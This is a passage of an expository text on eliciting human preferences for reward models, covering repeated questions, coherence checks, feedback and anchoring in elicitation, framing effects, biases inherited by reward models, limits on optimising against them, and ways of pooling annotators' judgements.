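A data collector can still learn a good deal from repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The gap is needed because people who remember their first answer may repeat it just to be consistent, as Ariely's students seem to have done. The suggested 15 to 20 repeats per person are too few to judge an individual. Someone who would give the same answer 80 per cent of the time in the long run could easily score 70 or 90 per cent on 20 repeats. But pooling the repeats across annotators can show which kinds of question people answer almost at random.

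Collectors can test whether wording affects answers by giving equivalent versions of a question to different annotators, which adds almost nothing to the cost of annotation. The same test would work for the principles in a constitution. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that people might endorse "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" at different rates, though they haven't tested this.

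Annotators should also have a "no opinion" option, separate from the option to call two responses equally good, because a tie is evidence that the reward gap is close to zero, while "no opinion" is not evidence about the gap. Some people will choose "no opinion" to save effort and others because they are conscientious about their doubts, so the collector should record who chooses it and on which items. Ghafouri and colleagues advise against penalising anyone for choosing it.

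Finally, collectors can record how strongly people prefer their choice and keep that information, which developers have commonly discarded before training. The experiments on coherent arbitrariness suggest that one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", but collectors can calibrate the labels by repeating items and checking how often people make the same choice. If choices marked "slightly better" come out the same way 62.5 per cent of the time, that implies a 75 per cent chance of picking the preferred answer each time, and a reward gap of 1.10. If those marked "much better" do so 82 per cent of the time, the chance is 90 per cent and the gap is 2.20. This calculation assumes that people who use the same label waver about equally and don't remember their first answer.

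## Asking extra questions and showing people what their answers imply

A model fitted to a person's answers also predicts her answers to many questions she was never asked. Facilitators can ask her one of these questions and compare her answer with the prediction, or tell her the prediction and ask whether she accepts it. They ask a new question more often than they repeat an old one to see whether she gives the same answer twice.

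### A word with two meanings

Two answers are enough to determine a normal distribution. Suppose the paediatrician had given only her median for recovery time, 20 days, and her upper quartile, 27. A normal curve would have fitted both exactly and put her lower quartile at 13 days, but her actual answer was 15. The facilitator finds out that the curve has the wrong shape only because he asked a third question, about the lower quartile.

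Elicitation texts call asking extra questions "overfitting" and recommend it. Mikkola and colleagues give the usual defence, that an expert's answers are imprecise, so a compromise among several probably represents her knowledge more faithfully. In machine learning, the word means nearly the opposite. An overfitted model reproduces accidents of its data, typically because it has too little data for the number of parameters it can adjust. A curve fixed by two answers is overfitted in that sense, since it preserves any error the expert made in either of them, and a third answer helps correct this.

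More data doesn't always mean more redundancy. For InstructGPT, the model on which OpenAI based ChatGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the developers converted each ranking into all the pairwise comparisons it implied, so nine responses yielded 36 comparisons. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, explains that the developers processed all the comparisons from one prompt together because they were so closely correlated that the reward model would otherwise have overfitted. The 36 comparisons also can't contradict one another, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C, even if she would have chosen C when shown only those two. Ranking saves a great deal of effort, but it hides the inconsistencies that separate questions would have exposed.

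### Three comparisons and one contradiction

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 75 per cent preference for A over B and for B over C implies a 90 per cent preference for A over C. Suppose the developer also asks about A and C directly, and the figure is 65 per cent. If he had asked only the first two questions, the model would have fitted the answers perfectly and he would have gone on believing the 90 per cent figure.

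The predicted reward gap between A and C is 2.20, but a 65 per cent preference means a gap of only ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. Chance might explain the difference of 1.58 if the developer has little data. Sampling error would produce a discrepancy this large roughly 7 per cent of the time with 20 judgements of each pair, but less than once in 10,000 times with 100.

Even then, it doesn't follow that anybody has been inconsistent. Imagine 100 annotators who each hold a firm ranking:

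| Ranking, best first | Annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 |
| C, A, B | 25 |
| B, A, C | 15 |
| B, C, A | 10 |

Of these people, 75 prefer A to B, 75 prefer B to C and 65 prefer A to C. Each person is consistent, and the error is the assumption that a single set of rewards describes them all. The developer can distinguish this error from inconsistent answers by individuals only if the same people judge all three pairs.

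When one person does judge all three, she may go round in a circle, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. That is weak evidence against her. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with preferences of 75, 75 and 90 per cent, will still produce a circle this often:

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90 = 11%.

Someone who decides three pairwise comparisons by coin toss produces a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) 25 per cent of the time, so she passes the test three times out of four. Coherence checks, like repeated questions, are therefore poor at catching individuals who answer at random, but a cycle rate close to 25 per cent over several hundred sets of three would be a strong sign of near-random answers.

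### Settling the difference

The simplest remedy is to spread the discrepancy evenly, as least squares does. Each gap moves by a third of the 1.58 discrepancy, and the fitted preferences become 64, 64 and 76 per cent, each 11 percentage points away from what people said. Ordinary reward-model training gives the same percentages when each pair has the same number of judgements.

There is good evidence that averaging a person's answers to a factual question improves accuracy. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig in which people estimated a quantity, considered why they might be wrong, and estimated again. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 7 points for averaging two different people's estimates. In another study, waiting three weeks before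 the second estimate raised the reduction in error from 6 to 16 per cent. One person's mistakes partly cancel out, and they cancel more when she has had time to forget her first answer. Questions about values have no true figure for the average to approach, so averaging gives only a steadier account of what she tends to say.

With a noise model, the facilitator can divide the discrepancy unevenly. Suppose the comparison of A with C always came at the end of a long session, so he assumes its gap has a typical error twice as large as the others. He then assigns two-thirds of the discrepancy to that gap.

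| Treatment | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as given | 75% | 75% | 65% |
| First two questions only | 75% | 75% | 90% (predicted) |
| Equal averaging | 64% | 64% | 76% |
| Noise model that distrusts the third answer | 70% | 70% | 84% |

The last row depends entirely on the assumption about the long session. Without evidence for that assumption, the facilitator is choosing which answers to believe.

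Only going back to the respondents can reveal the cause. An annotator may say that she misread C, or that C is funny and A is not, which she noticed only when she saw the two side by side. In the second case she means all her answers, and one score per response can't represent them. Averaging would have hidden that. But going back takes time, and the developer must still be able to reach the person. It also doesn't help with the 100 annotators in the table of rankings, because none of them has anything to correct.

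### A translator disagrees with his own forecast

Feedback means showing the expert what the fitted model implies and letting her revise her answers. *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (Hosack, 2023) lists it among five established principles of elicitation. Hosack's method builds a model that re-expresses the expert's answers without losing any information. Because the model reproduces every answer, a poor fit can't reveal mistakes, so catching them depends more on the graphs and figures she sees during the session.

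*Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances* (Alhussain and Oakley, 2017) describes one such session, in which a translator judged how long he would take to translate a page of Lajos Egri's *The Art of Creative Writing* from English into Arabic. Some pages take longer than others, so the facilitator needed both his average time and the spread around it. The translator was 90 per cent sure that his average lay between 30 and 40 minutes. Few people can judge a variance directly, so the facilitator asked what share of pages would take between 35 and 45 minutes if the average were 35. The translator gave an approximate lower limit of 33 per cent and an upper limit of 40 per cent. For a normal distribution, those limits imply a standard deviation between 7.8 and 10.3 minutes.

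He then saw what his answers implied. The curve for his average time gave a 1 per cent chance of an average below 28 minutes and a 1 per cent chance of one above 42, and he accepted that. He also accepted two bell curves of page times, one for each end of his range. Then the facilitator asked him to imagine a book of 100 pages and showed him the fitted time for the fifth quickest page, which he thought was too long. He changed his two percentages to 30 and 35, which raised the standard deviation to between 9.6 and 11.9 minutes, and was satisfied.

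The paper gives the interval he objected to as 12 to 23 minutes, but his first answers imply about 15 to 26. The printed figures match his revised answers, so they are probably the times he eventually accepted. The direction of the change is the same either way.

The bell curves the translator approved already contained the mistake he later noticed. He knew what a quick page was like but had no such experience of probability densities. Feedback seems to work best when it describes something experts have met in their own work, though this is only one translator on one task. He still found the questions hard after three practice exercises. The final curve matched his opinion better, but Alhussain and Oakley do not report timing him, so we can't tell whether his opinion was right.

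The facilitator also has to choose which implications to show. Gosling suggests the tertiles of the fitted curve, the points that divide it into three equally likely parts. In his example, a normal and a Cauchy distribution share the same quartiles, and their upper tertiles are 0.43 and 0.39. He assumes that the expert can't judge values more finely than 0.05, so she would accept either. But the value with a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded is 2.3 for the normal and more than 21 for the Cauchy. To learn which curve she believes, the facilitator should show her these extreme values, even though people judge extremes badly. Gosling concedes that no amount of feedback will make her judgements more precise.

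### Feedback on accuracy

Weather forecasters get another kind of feedback, because they know by the next day whether it rained. Feedback on accuracy trains people for future judgements, whereas showing someone a fitted curve helps her correct the judgement she is making now.

The evidence for accuracy feedback is mixed. Wintle and colleagues cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, which covered 607 effects and 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse. Just telling people the right answers does little to improve their probability forecasts unless the answers form a pattern they can learn from. Showing them how their confidence compares with their record works better. A forecaster who learns that her "90 per cent sure" ranges contain the truth only half the time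 knows to widen them. In one study, this kind of feedback improved people's later estimates of species abundance.

Feedback on implications has less research behind it. Mikkola and colleagues cite a 1994 study of 192 people by Jan van Lenthe, whose computer program showed people the consequences of a probability assessment while they were making it. Their assessments became more accurate and better calibrated. But those consequences were the scores they could earn once the truth was known, so the program combined the two kinds of feedback.

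Developers can give annotators feedback on accuracy when the task is to check facts or apply the developer's own standards. On a question of values, marking an answer "incorrect" would mean only that the developer disagrees. Showing annotators what their answers imply doesn't require a correct answer, so this kind of feedback could carry over to questions of values.

### When feedback becomes an anchor

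Software produced the translator's page times, which breaks the Sheffield rule that every number should come from the expert. A more tired or more deferential person might have accepted them without checking. In the choice-blindness experiment, most people did not object when a response they had rejected was presented as their own choice. Mikkola and colleagues add that an expert's verdict on a fitted prior may suffer from the same biases as her answers. An overconfident expert, for instance, will probably accept a curve that is too narrow.

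As with AI suggestions on an annotation screen, the remedy is to ask first. The facilitator could ask the translator for the time of his fifth quickest page before revealing the model's prediction. The question would then also serve as a redundant question, and the facilitator could record how far apart the two figures were before either could influence the other.

It also helps to invite disagreement. Alhussain and Oakley's facilitator asked the translator whether an equally knowledgeable person might put the average at 20 or 50 minutes, both well outside the fitted range. He said that would surprise him. Wintle and colleagues report that asking people for reasons against their own answers improves their calibration. A facilitator does better to ask "Why might this curve be wrong?" than "Does this look right?", because it is easy to just say yes to the second question.

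### What annotators could be shown

The developer of a reward model could show annotators the ranking their answers imply, a written summary of the principles behind that ranking, or the behaviour of a system trained on it.

Some annotation tools already do part of this. Shi describes an interface for training simulated agents that arranges many behaviours in a circular chart, marks the annotator's earlier preferences in colour and suggests which groups to compare next. It is meant to reduce the effort of comparing behaviours two at a time. But an annotator who can see her earlier choices can also keep her later ones in line with them, as Ariely's students seem to have done with prices, so consistency is no longer evidence of a settled view. To keep the consistency check useful, a developer could hide the earlier choices until the annotator has answered the redundant questions.

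The reward model's behaviour is the nearest equivalent of the fifth quickest page. The model picks between two new responses, and the annotator says whether she agrees. But an ordinary reward model pools many people's answers, so if she disagrees, she can't tell whether the model got her preferences wrong or the other annotators outvoted her. Giving her the kind of feedback the translator had requires a model of one person.

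### Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that makes such a model through conversation. They call it Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, and it works as follows:

1. The user names a value, such as respect. The system sorts a large pool of an agent's behaviour into clusters and shows her a typical example from each. She says whether the agent was respectful and why.
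2. A language model guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she might consider. It might say that she seems to care whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and ask about stealing apples or picking up rubbish.
3. She confirms, corrects or adds to the list. If her view has changed, she can judge the first examples again.
4. The system looks for the new example it is least sure about and asks her to explain that one too.
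5. A language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge any further behaviour as she would.

The second step is feedback on a fitted model, in ordinary words instead of a curve.

In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether an agent picking apples on a small grid was behaving respectfully. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm somebody. After the conversation, each person labelled 50 cases, and the researchers used 20 of these to test the models. They mainly compared their system with a similar one that had no reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on up to 30 of each person's other labels, one for each person and one for everybody together. In the first study, "accuracy" gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

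| | Respect (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Reflection added 9 points in the first study (95 per cent interval 5 to 13) and 12 in the second (4 to 27). The second interval is wide because that study had only nine participants. People's ideas of respect differed widely. One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own quarter of the grid, while three others each used seven features. Only two participants used the same set. This probably explains why pooling everyone's labels failed for respect but worked for the car, where people agreed more.

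The comparison gave the dialogue an advantage, however. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of the system, explains that the version without reflection used only what people had said before the reflective step, so it had less information. Some of the gain may come from the extra text. A fairer control would have let people spend the same time explaining more examples.

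A second difficulty is that the system's suggestions may have anchored participants. They labelled the test cases after the conversation, and several said that the suggestions had changed their definition of respect. A model given the whole conversation should predict those labels better than one given only the earlier part, even if the new ideas came from the system. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether participants discovered what they thought or adopted what the system proposed. Collecting some labels before the conversation, or giving different people different suggestions, would help to distinguish the two.

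The dialogue needed only four to six examples from each person, but it took longer than labelling. It averaged 16 minutes in the first study, on respect, and 18 in the second, on car dilemmas. At the speed people worked, labelling 30 cases took about eight minutes for respect and seven for the car dilemmas. The dialogue produced a better model than labelling did for respect, but a worse one for the car dilemmas. The networks trained on people's labels had an advantage, because people labelled their cases after the dialogue had made them think. The language models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, so a current version might generalise better from the same conversation.

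### Choosing the next question

The fourth step of the dialogue is an example of active elicitation, in which software picks each question according to the answers so far. The system scores its uncertainty about a case as

1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|,

which is 1 when the two are equally likely and close to 0 when it is nearly sure. It asks about the case with the highest score. Other methods pick whichever question should be most informative. Mikkola and colleagues recommend active elicitation because experts' time is expensive, but they know of no proof that it will eventually settle on the expert's true prior.

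Active elicitation tends to skip the questions that check whether a person's answers are coherent. For a Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the person prefers one option, so a question with a predicted 90 per cent answer carries about half as much information as one with a predicted 75. After the first two comparisons in the earlier example, software would therefore put A against C near the bottom of its list, even though that question exposed the contradiction. The software chooses questions on the assumption that its model is right, so a developer who uses active elicitation should reserve some redundant questions, not chosen by the model, to test that assumption. Active elicitation also tends to select close calls, where people are least likely to have a settled view.

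Suppose annotators compare response A with B, and B with C. Also asking them to compare A with C for every such pair of comparisons raises the cost by half, which adds $250,000 to a $500,000 contract. Asking for the third comparison in only one case in ten adds $25,000 and still gives thousands of checks on a large dataset. If each prompt has only two responses, the developer has to generate another one first.

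Feedback takes more time because each person must receive it separately. Sixteen minutes of dialogue with each of 1,000 annotators comes to about 270 hours for a single value. A developer could instead hold the full conversation with a few dozen of them, note which kinds of answer they revise, and reword the questions that led to those answers before anyone else sees them.

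## When the fitted model reflects the questioner

The translator could reject a page time that looked too long. But the facilitator had already decided to ask about page times, to fit a normal distribution, and to question one translator instead of ten. Respondents rarely see such decisions, so they can't correct them, and feedback on the fitted curve won't necessarily reveal them.

### Decisions behind a prior

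Stefan, Evans and Wagenmakers (2022), in *Practical Challenges and Methodological Flexibility in Prior Elicitation*, sort an analyst's decisions into three groups: how to set up the elicitation, how to question the experts and how to combine their answers. They argue that different decisions could produce very different priors from the same experts.

One example in their synopsis on the Bayesian Spectacles blog is the choice of a curve to fit an expert's median and quartiles. Gosling's expert, whose answers fit a normal distribution and a Cauchy equally well, shows what this choice can do to a conclusion. Suppose a single measurement now arrives, with a standard error of 1. Bayes's rule gives these estimates:

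| Measurement | Estimate with the normal prior | Estimate with the Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

The choice of curve hardly matters if the measurement is close to what she expected. If the measurement is far from what she expected, the normal prior pulls the estimate halfway back to zero, while with the Cauchy prior the estimate stays close to the measurement. Gosling advises facilitators to check how much their results depend on the prior's tails.

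An analyst who wanted a particular result could try several curves and report the one that produced it. Stefan, Evans and Wagenmakers warn that such hidden choices can compromise elicitation when researchers have an incentive to abuse them, and they ask analysts to document each decision.

### Six experts and 1,710 tests

A companion study, *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference* (Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues, 2022), is more reassuring. The researchers asked six psychologists at the University of Amsterdam what "small-to-medium" effects look like in their fields. Each expert placed virtual chips in ten bins, and software fitted a curve that the expert could adjust. The researchers then used the six curves as priors to re-analyse 855 t-tests, which compare averages, and 855 correlations from published psychology. For each test they calculated a Bayes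 factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none.

The experts' expectations differed widely. On a standard scale where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium, one expected effects of about 0.1 and another about 0.6. Yet for most pairs of priors, the Bayes factors favoured the same hypothesis in over 90 per cent of tests. The lowest figure for any pair was 77.5 per cent, and that pair included the expert who expected tiny effects. No test gave strong evidence for an effect under one prior and strong evidence against it under another.

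The strength of the evidence varied more from prior to prior. The researchers called evidence strong if it favoured one hypothesis by more than ten to one. Most pairs of priors agreed fairly well on whether evidence was strong, but agreement involving that same expert fell as low as 47 per cent. According to a summary on the same blog, different priors rarely change the category of evidence, which understates the disagreement in that expert's case. Some other differences matter less than they appear to. For a correlation of 0.3 among 260 people, one expert's prior gave a Bayes factor of 110,157 and another's gave 60,436. Anyone who started with even odds would be more than 99.99 per cent sure of the effect with either prior.

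Priors can therefore vary widely without changing the conclusion. But this study used almost the same method with all six experts. They answered the same question with the same software, and the researchers told them to assume that the effect was real and positive, so the results are weak evidence about how much the analyst's own decisions matter. The results also depend on having data that can outweigh a poor prior, which a developer training a system on a reward model's scores doesn't have.

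### The same decisions in a reward model

A developer decides whom to ask, which prompts to show, which answers to discard and which language model to turn into the reward model. Each decision can change the result even if every annotator answers carefully.

Suppose 90 per cent of nurses and 30 per cent of patients prefer response A to response B. In a pool with four nurses for every patient, 78 per cent of people prefer A, but in a pool with four patients for every nurse, 58 per cent prefer B. Discarding answers can also change the majority verdict, as it did for nearly a fifth of the prompts in one dataset when Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators.

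The choice of prompts has subtler effects, much as the choice of opening statements can steer a public consultation. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model gave "homosexuals" one of its very lowest scores, below most insults. In a related test on more than 7,000 things and concepts, human volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average.

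The researchers think such words probably appeared too often in unsafe or rejected responses, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves, but they did not trace this through the training data. If they are right, the developers' choice of examples prejudiced the models, even if no annotator shared that prejudice.

The starting language model fills in whatever the answers leave open, much as the family of curves does in prior elicitation. Two of the ten reward models shared a developer and preference data, but one started from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring answers to a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "love" and the Llama version to forms of "freedom".

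In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed this up with 54 variations of the question. They used a published list of words about achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends". On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from Gemma-based models included five relationship words and no achievement words, while those from Llama-based models included 3.67 relationship words and 2.33 achievement words. The same difference appeared in the language models before any reward training, and it persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. A developer who picks a base model for its speed or price therefore also chooses values, usually without consulting anyone about them.

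### One pair of responses, two questions

The developer also chooses how to word the question, and the usual test of a reward model can miss the effect of that choice entirely. Suppose 1,000 annotators compare a long response, A, with a short one, B. Half see "Which response is more helpful?", and 80 per cent of them choose A. The other half see "Which response would you send to a friend?", and 60 per cent choose A. The reward gap is ln 4, or 1.39, for the "helpful" question and ln 1.5, or 0.41, for the "friend" question. If the developer pools the answers, A gets 70 per cent and the gap is 0.85.

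Neither question supports a gap of 0.85, which depends on how often the developer happened to ask each one. If nine annotators in ten had seen the "helpful" question, the pooled preference would have been 78 per cent and the gap 1.27. The reward model has overfitted to the framing, because it reproduces an accident of data collection.

Developers normally test a reward model on a random share of the comparisons that they held out from training. Here, the held-out comparisons contain the same mix of questions as the training data, so about 70 per cent of the annotators choose A, as the model predicts, and the model looks well calibrated. Collecting more data in the same way would only bring the predicted and observed percentages closer together.

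To expose the problem, the developer has to hold out all the answers to one question. A model trained only on the "helpful" question predicts that 80 per cent will send A to a friend, but only 60 per cent do. A hundred answers to each question are enough to detect this, because a difference of 20 percentage points is then about three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. The developer needs to compare percentages as well as accuracy. A model trained on either question will pick A, the majority's choice on both questions, so counting correct winners would not reveal the difference.

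The same reasoning applies to interfaces and to the people who run the annotation. A developer with data from three contractors can train on two and test on the third. If the predictions fail, the cause might be the third contractor's interface, instructions or workers. Assigning workers to interfaces at random would separate these explanations.

For this purpose, the number of wordings matters more than the number of answers. Suppose the reward gap for a typical pair varies across reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over two wordings is then uncertain by about 0.35, even with a million answers to each. With ten wordings, the uncertainty falls to 0.16. A held-out wording shows how far the result depends on the question, but not which question was the right one to ask, especially if people form their preferences while answering.

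### Where a reward model departs from its data

A reward model can also learn something other than what its annotators said. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, looked for this in two versions of an open reward model. The later version's training included HH-RLHF, the collection of comparisons that Wu also used, and the earlier version's did not. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the text for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the qualities that the dataset's creators wanted to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were things a model might learn to reward by accident. The researchers then fitted

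reward = (constant for each prompt) + Σ (imprint of the feature) × (1 if the text has it, 0 if not) + error.

A feature's imprint is how many points it adds to the reward when the other features stay the same. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version, where harmless text scored lower than harmful text, to 2.09 in the later one. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The training worked broadly as intended, but eloquence still added about two-fifths as much to the reward as harmlessness did.

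Revel and colleagues also counted the pairs where the reward model scored the response that people had rejected higher than the one they had chosen, which they call alignment resistance. It fell from 43 per cent of pairs to 26 per cent with the new training. But in 8 per cent of pairs, the earlier version had matched the annotators' preference and the later one did not.

Some of this resistance may be a strength rather than a failure. GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with the annotators on 86 per cent of the pairs that both versions got "right", but on only 34 per cent of the pairs that both got "wrong". The annotators may have made mistakes on those pairs, as Wu's estimate of errors in the same dataset suggests. Or the two AI systems may share a standard of helpfulness that differs from the annotators'. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. GPT-4 Turbo's labels also showed no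 difference between the responses in 73 per cent of all pairs, so the agreement rates cover only the other 27 per cent.

In a final test, another language model changed the style of about 1,600 pairs while trying to keep their meaning. Agreement with the annotators fell from 74 to 71 per cent. Only changes in tone had a clear effect: when the rewriting made a chosen response less positive, the odds of a new error rose by about 13 per cent. This test also holds out by wording, but it varies the responses instead of the question. The effect is small, but a random split of the original data would not have shown it.

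### "Best" is not the opposite of "worst"

The reward models that Christian, Kirk and colleagues studied were also sensitive to a question's framing. The researchers had the models score words as answers to two questions, one asking for the best thing ever and the other for the worst, and compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative each word is. On the "best" question, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. On the "worst" question, five models showed the reverse. Many words scored badly as answers to both questions.

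People show a similar pattern. When offered an exciting but expensive holiday and a plain one with no great strengths or faults, they tend to pick the exciting one both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. Christian and colleagues point out that annotators are normally asked only for the better response. They suggest that this may leave reward models poor at telling bad responses apart, which is a problem if the aim is to prevent harm. This is plausible, but their experiment changed the prompts given to finished reward models, not the question annotators were asked. A developer could test the idea by asking half the annotators which response is worse.

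The ten models also disagreed with one another, although all were built with similar aims and nine ranked in the top twenty on a public leaderboard. On the list of more than 7,000 things, five models ranked "Unconditional love" first and another ranked "Sports bra" first. Two models typically put a pair of items in the same order about 78 per cent of the time (Kendall correlation 0.55). A model and the human volunteers agreed a little under two-thirds of the time (0.29).

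These figures probably exaggerate the differences that matter in practice. Reward models mostly learn from full replies, so isolated words and phrases are unfamiliar inputs. The volunteers were also not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models were not given. Even so, developers can't assume that highly ranked reward models are interchangeable.

### Optimisation magnifies the error

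A small error in a reward model can become a large one when the developer trains a system on its scores. In the example of the long and short responses, suppose the "friend" question comes closer to what users want. The "helpful" question gives A an extra 0.98 of reward, the difference between 1.39 and 0.41. Suppose also that it does the same for every long response, and that long and short responses are otherwise equally good.

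Suppose the reference model writes a long response 20 per cent of the time. Under the formula for RLHF's optimum, training multiplies the odds of a long response by exp(0.98/β), where β is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The share of long responses rises to 40 per cent when β is 1 and to 97 per cent when β is 0.2. The reward model's error is the same in both cases, but it changes the system's behaviour much more when the penalty is weaker.

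In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this kind of optimisation goes wrong. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its preferences and then optimised against those. The score the fixed model gave at first rose with the square root of the divergence from the starting system, then declined. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in methods that train directly on comparisons and methods that pick the highest-scoring response.

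The amount of optimisation a reward model can bear depends on how much data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified setting,

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, K is the divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. Each term inside the minimum is a separate limit. A system that stays close to its starting point can't become very selective, which gives the limit K. The other limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and the developer has no information about the rest. Selection can at best find the highest reward among the responses that the data cover, and that maximum grows very slowly with their number.

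Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by only about a fifth. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and faster growth risks over-optimisation. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in results.

One large reward model labeled all of those comparisons, with at most random noise added. No wording or interface pushed the labels in a consistent direction. The result therefore shows developers how to handle too little data, but collecting more comparisons would not remove a bias like the extra 0.98.

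### Several reward models from several framings

Statisticians handle doubts about a prior with sensitivity analysis, in which they repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors and see whether the conclusion changes. Falconer and colleagues suggest this as a remedy for inaccurate elicitation, though they note that the analyst must first judge how uncertain the original prior was. Stefan and colleagues offer their three checks as a template: whether the evidence changes direction, whether it changes category, and how much its size changes.

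A developer could do much the same with reward models:

1. Collect judgements of the same responses under several wordings, and assign annotators to wordings at random.
2. Train one reward model on each wording, using the same base model and the same amount of data. Train two more on separate samples from a single wording, to see how much they differ by chance.
3. Compare the models on new pairs. Count how often they favour different responses and how often a clear preference becomes a close call, and measure how far the reward gaps differ.
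4. Let each model pick the best of many responses, because models that agree on ordinary pairs may still disagree about which response is best.
5. Report the disagreement along with the pooled result.

For the pair A and B, and for a second pair, C and D, the report might look like this, with reward gaps in brackets:

| Pair | "Helpful" question | "Friend" question | Pooled | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
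| A over B | 80% (1.39) | 60% (0.41) | 70% (0.85) | People prefer A, but the strength depends on the question |
| C over D | 60% (0.41) | 45% (−0.20) | 52.5% (0.10) | The preferred response depends on the question |

From the pooled figures alone, a developer would infer a firm preference for A and a slight one for C. With the full table, a cautious developer could train on the smaller gap for A and B, and leave C and D out until somebody has decided which question matters. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that pessimistic scoring and combining several reward models can reduce the harm from over-optimisation. But with such caution, the system will also learn less from preferences that were real and strong.

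Under the formula above, a developer who divides 100,000 comparisons equally among five wordings lowers each model's possible gain by only about 7 per cent, or somewhat more if few responses suit each prompt. Training five models instead of one takes more computing, but annotation is often the larger expense.

Deciding which wordings to include is harder. A developer who uses five near-copies of one question will get reassuring agreement, and adding one absurd question will produce alarming disagreement. Because the developer has an interest in the result, it would be better for someone else to write the alternatives.

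Agreement among reward models can also come from a bias they share. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the opinions of different social groups. On PRISM, the models' measured match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is perfect. Part of that range may be an artefact of converting rewards into probabilities, which makes a model with more widely spread scores look more opinionated. But when Elle ranked 60 American groups by how well each model matched them, the seven rankings were fairly similar, with an average correlation of 0.67. People from the South and people with less formal education tended to rank well, while Hindus and Buddhists ranked near the bottom. Comparing the models only with one another would not have revealed this pattern, which Elle found by comparing them with the groups' own survey answers.

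## Combining specialists by formula

Most elicitations involve several experts, and most reward models learn from many annotators, so someone has to decide how to turn conflicting answers into one result. In mathematical aggregation, people answer separately and a formula combines their answers. Researchers know a good deal about which formulas work for estimates, but little of that knowledge helps with values.

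### Two ways to average

Suppose two paediatricians consider whether a child will recover within six months. One gives a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities, which is 0.70 if the weights are equal. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities instead, after raising each to the power of its expert's weight:

pooled p(outcome) = c × p₁(outcome)^w₁ × p₂(outcome)^w₂.

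The weights add up to one, and the constant c makes the pooled probabilities add up to one too. For a yes-or-no question, the formula averages the logarithms of the odds. The paediatricians' odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the pooled odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' evidence.

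The two rules differ most when an expert is nearly certain. If the doubtful paediatrician had said 0.001, the linear pool would be 0.45 and the logarithmic pool 0.09. Under the logarithmic rule, a single expert who says zero makes the pooled probability zero.

Developers of reward models use both rules, often without naming them. Suppose half the annotators choose response A over B 90 per cent of the time and the other half choose it 50 per cent of the time. If a developer trains one reward model on all the answers together, A wins 70 per cent of the time in the training data, which is the linear pool. If the developer instead trains a reward model for each half and averages the rewards, A's reward exceeds B's by 1.10. That corresponds to A winning 75 per cent of the time, which is the logarithmic pool. Under the formula for RLHF's optimum, averaging two groups' rewards also gives the logarithmic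 pool of the systems each group would have produced separately. If one group's system would almost never give a certain response, the combined system will seldom give it either.

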